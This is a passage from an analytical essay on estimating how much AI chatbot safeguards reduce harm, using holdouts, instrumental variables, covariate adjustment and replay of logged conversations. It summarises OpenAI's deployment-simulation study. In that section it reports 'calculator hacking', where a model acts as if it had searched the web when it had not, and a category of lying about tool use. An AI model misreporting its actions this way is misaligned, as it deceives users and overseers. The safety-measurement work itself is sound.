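A *random holdout* is a randomly chosen group of users who go without the safeguard while everyone else gets it. In the running example, flagged accounts had the mode whether the rollout flag was on or off. Suppose the platform instead withholds the mode from a random sample of all users, flagged accounts included. The sample's harm rate is $0.2(150)+0.4(60)+0.4(20)=62$ per 100,000 messages, compared with 38 on the rest of the platform. Subtracting shows, without a control function, that the mode as deployed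 prevents 24 harms per 100,000 messages.

Exposure is still not random among users outside the holdout, so the analyst should not compare those who have the mode with those on old apps. The analyst can instead use the holdout as an instrument. Nobody in the holdout has the mode, so there are no always-takers, and dividing the difference between users outside and inside the holdout by the exposed share gives the average effect on everyone who gets the mode, $-24/0.6=-40$. A control function would be useful only for effects that the holdout does not identify, such as the effect the mode would have on users with old apps.

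Facebook measures advertising this way. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analyzed 663 of its experiments, with a median holdout of 10% of users and a median length of 30 days. In the median experiment, only 77% of the users assigned to an ad campaign saw an ad, partly because active users see more ads. The researchers therefore used random assignment as an instrument for exposure.

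Facebook also leaves out users whom the campaign could not have reached, by counting only people in either group for whom the ad entered at least one auction. An AI platform can do the same by running the safeguard's classifier on the holdout without letting it act, and recording when it would have acted. Comparing both groups from the first such moment in each conversation removes most of the messages that the safeguard can't affect.

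### How long to keep the holdout, and who bears the cost

A holdout that ends too soon misses changes in what people ask. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, notes that users may have learned from an old model not to try certain requests, and may take time to discover that a new one handles them differently. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users and found that people settle early into a way of writing to a chatbot, so habits may also be slow to change. A holdout should therefore include new accounts, whose users form their habits with the safeguard or without it depending on their assigned group, and the platform should report their results separately.

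Analysts often discard the first weeks of a test to keep a novelty effect from distorting the result. Li notes that this gives more weight to later prompts, which may differ most between the groups. Discarding the early weeks makes sense for estimating the long-run effect, but not for comparing replies to similar prompts.

A holdout exposes people to harm that the safeguard would have prevented. In the running example, the holdout needs about 84,000 independent messages to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 62 to 38, if the rest of the platform is much larger. The people who send those messages get about 20 more harmful replies than they would have with the mode. Halving the width of the confidence interval would raise the number of extra harmful replies to about 80. The platform should grade every message in the holdout, because ungraded messages carry the same added risk but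 don't improve the estimate.

Holding out 1% of users for ten weeks withholds the mode from as many messages as holding out 10% for one week, and it gives behavior more time to change. But the messages come from fewer users, so clustering reduces precision more.

Twenty extra harmful replies may be acceptable if the harm is an insult, but not if it is encouragement of suicide. The ethical objection to a randomized test is that the company withholds a protection it believes works, usually without asking the people affected. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, describe wider criticism of platform experiments for lacking consent and oversight, much of it prompted by a Facebook study that altered news feeds to see whether users' moods would change. Testing refusals is even harder to defend because, as *RAW* notes, the model has to deliberately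 comply with risky requests it would otherwise refuse.

A platform that can't give everyone the safeguard at once can randomize the order of access. This adds no delay on average, since some users have to wait anyway, but the riskiest users wait longer than they would if the platform served them first. The platform can also hold out only cases where it doubts that the safeguard helps, such as borderline messages where a needless refusal could also do harm. The estimate then applies only to those cases.

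A platform could also exempt the users at greatest risk from the holdout. In the running example, exempting the flagged accounts makes the holdout equivalent to the rollout flag. The analyst again gets −30 for the rollout group and learns nothing about the accounts where the mode prevents the most harm. For severe harms, I expect most safety teams would accept that limitation.

### How covariate adjustment compared with randomized tests

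Gordon and colleagues tested whether detailed user records can replace a holdout. They discarded the control group from each experiment and compared people who saw the ad with people who did not, adjusting for more than 5,000 user characteristics, including Facebook's own predictions of who would respond. They used two methods. Propensity score matching compares users with similar predicted chances of seeing the ad, and double machine learning combines flexible models of exposure and of the outcome. The table gives the median *lift*, the percentage by which ads increased an outcome among people who saw them.

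| Outcome | Randomized test | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning was closer to the randomized result than the raw comparison was in about four-fifths of cases, but it removed at least 80% of the bias in only a fifth to two-fifths, depending on the outcome. Gordon and colleagues attribute the remaining bias more to the data than to the models, because Facebook chooses an ad at each auction using details it does not keep for later analysis. An AI platform can avoid part of this problem by saving the router's score and threshold for every message, but it can't log why someone turned off a setting.

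Milli and colleagues studied that kind of choice in four randomized tests at Twitter, each with millions of users. In each test, one group never got a feature, while the other got it by default but could turn it off, and 1% to 10% of them did. They then compared users who kept the feature with users who turned it off, adjusting for up to 12 characteristics, such as account age, number of tweets and privacy settings.

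In three of the tests, the estimates had the wrong sign. They implied that personalized notifications, emails and timelines reduced the time people spent on Twitter, but the randomized tests found an increase. The fourth feature, a filter that hid low-quality notifications, most resembles a safeguard. It reduced how often users blocked strangers who mentioned them, but the observational estimates overstated the reduction by a factor of 2.5 to 5. Weighting made the two groups similar on almost all recorded characteristics, so the usual balance check did not reveal these errors.

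These studies test covariate adjustment in advertising and social media, not control functions for AI safeguards. They are good evidence that adjusting for a long list of user characteristics may not remove selection, but they don't show how well a control function would work with a rollout as its instrument. Both studies used random assignment as the instrument for their benchmark, and a linear control function with the same instrument would give an algebraically identical estimate. A more informative test would use an instrument that is not random. For example, a platform could roll out a safeguard region by region, randomize it within some regions, and check whether the estimate based on rollout timing matches the one based on randomization.

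No published study seems to have used a control function to estimate the effect of an AI safeguard from platform logs. *RAW* is probably the closest, but it adjusts only for recorded features and measures whether users keep writing, not harm. For one model, Koala-13b, this adjustment shrank the gap in continued use between refused and answered conversations from 21 percentage points to 3. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) also estimates effects on engagement.

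*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes handling unrecorded causes by logging what the system could have shown a user alongside what it did show, with the relative probability of each. This would suit a safeguard that sometimes acts at random better than one with a fixed threshold, which allows only one possible treatment for each message.

### What replay holds fixed and what it leaves out

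A *replay* keeps the logged conversation up to a user's message and regenerates only the next reply. Both versions of the reply answer the same message, so neither the user's choice of prompt nor the platform's choice of whom to protect can bias the comparison. The result is the fixed-prompt effect, which leaves out any change in what users write.

Li proves that replays and live tests converge on different quantities as samples grow, and gives an example in which a different model does better on each. An old and a new model are equally good at routine emails, and the new one is better at difficult ones. The new model's routine emails are also more impressive, so users move on to difficult requests, where both models fail more often. The new model does at least as well on any fixed set of prompts, but in a live test its success rate over two turns is 81%, compared with 87% for the old one.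 A safeguard could have a similar effect if it made people trust a chatbot with riskier problems.

Li also shows that the two methods must agree on the sign of an effect if the replay effect is at least as large as the product of two quantities: the share of prompts that change type, and the difference between the new system's highest and lowest failure rates across prompt types. In the earlier example, risky requests rose from 200 to 300 per 100,000 messages and the mode failed on 10% of them. The product is 10 per 100,000, so the change in prompts can't reverse a replay effect of −40. The platform has to estimate the change in prompts from past releases, and categories that are too broad will hide some of it.

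Replay that keeps the original conversation history can also miss a safeguard's effect on later turns, because each later prompt still follows the original reply. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) replaced one worrying chatbot reply with a safer one in 482 conversations and continued each version with a simulated user. The chatbot's later replies remained less worrying for at least five turns.

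The problem is worse for agents, which act on the results of their own earlier steps. *The Replay Gap* (2026) found that if another model takes over early in a task, replay evaluates 92% to 97% of the later decisions in situations that would never have arisen. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) instead randomizes interventions at individual decisions and measures the final outcome, which includes the effects on the agent's later steps.

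Simulated users could fill in the missing turns, but they can reintroduce selection bias. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) found that a language model's simulated users often differed between treatment arms in ways that the treatment should not affect. The model infers what sort of person would be in each situation, so changing the treatment also changes the simulated user.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

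The largest published test of replay is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI took conversations with an older model, regenerated the last reply with the model it was about to release, and compared the predicted rates of bad behavior with the rates after release. The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series models and 20 categories of behavior, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools.

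Replay predicted the direction of large changes well. When the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for a test set of prompts on which earlier models had failed. With smaller changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the test set in 16.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model's rates. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Among the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was more accurate in 8. This is mildly encouraging for evaluating safeguards, because platforms introduce them to change a rate.

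The largest error was for "calculator hacking," in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the prompts and model then matched production, any remaining difference had to come mainly from the replay environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors, and without its effect the largest would have been a factor of about 2.5.

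A 2.5-fold error is still larger than the effect of a safeguard that halves harm. A platform should therefore compare a replay with the safeguard to a replay without it, rather than to a logged rate. Errors that change both replayed rates by the same factor cancel when the analyst divides one rate by the other. A tool that works badly only when the safeguard is on would still bias the result.

The study also suggests that before-and-after comparisons can mislead, because the rate of a typical behavior varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to system prompts may explain some of this variation. OpenAI's check against production tests whether replay predicts a new model's rates. The check was not randomized, and it doesn't test whether replay isolates the effect of one safeguard.

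Outside researchers can run replays on public conversations, though less accurately. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate 95% of the time. Errors were about 37 times larger for agent-related behaviors than for the rest, so public chats are a poor basis for testing safeguards on agents.

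### When replay gives −22 and the logs give −30

Suppose the platform in the running example identifies the rollout group from records made before launch and replays the prompts those users sent while the flag was off. As before, 200 of every 100,000 messages are risky requests, and 30% of those get a harmful reply without the mode, which makes 60 harms. With the mode, the share is 19% this time, which makes 38. Replay therefore gives an effect of −22 harms per 100,000 messages, while the rollout flag gives −30 for the same compliers.

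Chance could explain the gap, because −22 is well within the earlier confidence interval of −51 to −9. Reducing the margin of error to 8 would take about 540,000 messages per arm from the rollout group alone. The replay estimate also has a margin of error, which the platform can reduce by replaying more prompts and generating several replies to each.

If the gap persists in a larger sample, users may have adapted to the mode by sending fewer risky requests. If the mode fails on 19% of these requests, users would have to send about 158 per 100,000 messages instead of 200 to bring harm down to 30. Alternatively, the flag may have changed something else, which would violate exclusion. A direct effect of −3.2 over the whole platform would be enough to explain the gap, because $(-12+3.2)/0.4=-22$. Or the replay may not match production, for instance because it lacks the account history that the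 mode uses there.

The table gives the results that each explanation predicts if it accounts for the whole gap.

| Check | Users adapt to the mode | The flag changes something else | The replay is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky requests in the rollout group, flag off and on | 200 and 158 | 200 and 158 if the change affects what users write, otherwise 200 and 200 | 200 and 200 |
| Harm when the platform replays flag-on prompts with the mode (the log has 30) | 30 | 30 if the change affects what users write, 38 if it affects replies | 38 |
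| Harm among flagged accounts when the flag comes on | No change | Falls if the change reaches them | No change |

Counting risky requests is the easiest check, because a classifier can do it for every message. Replaying the flag-on prompts with the mode is the fidelity test that OpenAI used. If the result is 38 instead of 30, engineers should add everything else that the flag controls to the replay and run it again. If the result is then 30, the gap probably came from one of those other changes, such as a newer model, and if it is still 38, the gap probably came from the replay environment.

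A drop in risky requests is harder to interpret, because a new reporting button could cause it as easily as the mode. Flagged accounts would respond only to the button, though perhaps not in the same way as other users. Randomizing the mode and the button separately would settle which one caused the drop.

The analyst can also compare the log and replay estimates on each user's first risky message after launch, when few users will have had a reason to adapt. If the estimates match on first messages and differ only on later ones, adaptation is the likely cause, provided the button also had no effect on the first message.

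The company's report should depend on what caused the gap between the two estimates. If users adapted to the mode, both estimates are right. The mode prevents 22 harms per 100,000 messages by improving replies to the same prompts, and another 8 by changing what people ask. If the button caused the gap, −22 is the better estimate for the mode, and the other 8 are due to the button. If the replay was unfaithful, the company should keep −30 and fix the replay before using it to choose the next safeguard. In all three cases, it would be wrong to average the two estimates and report −26.
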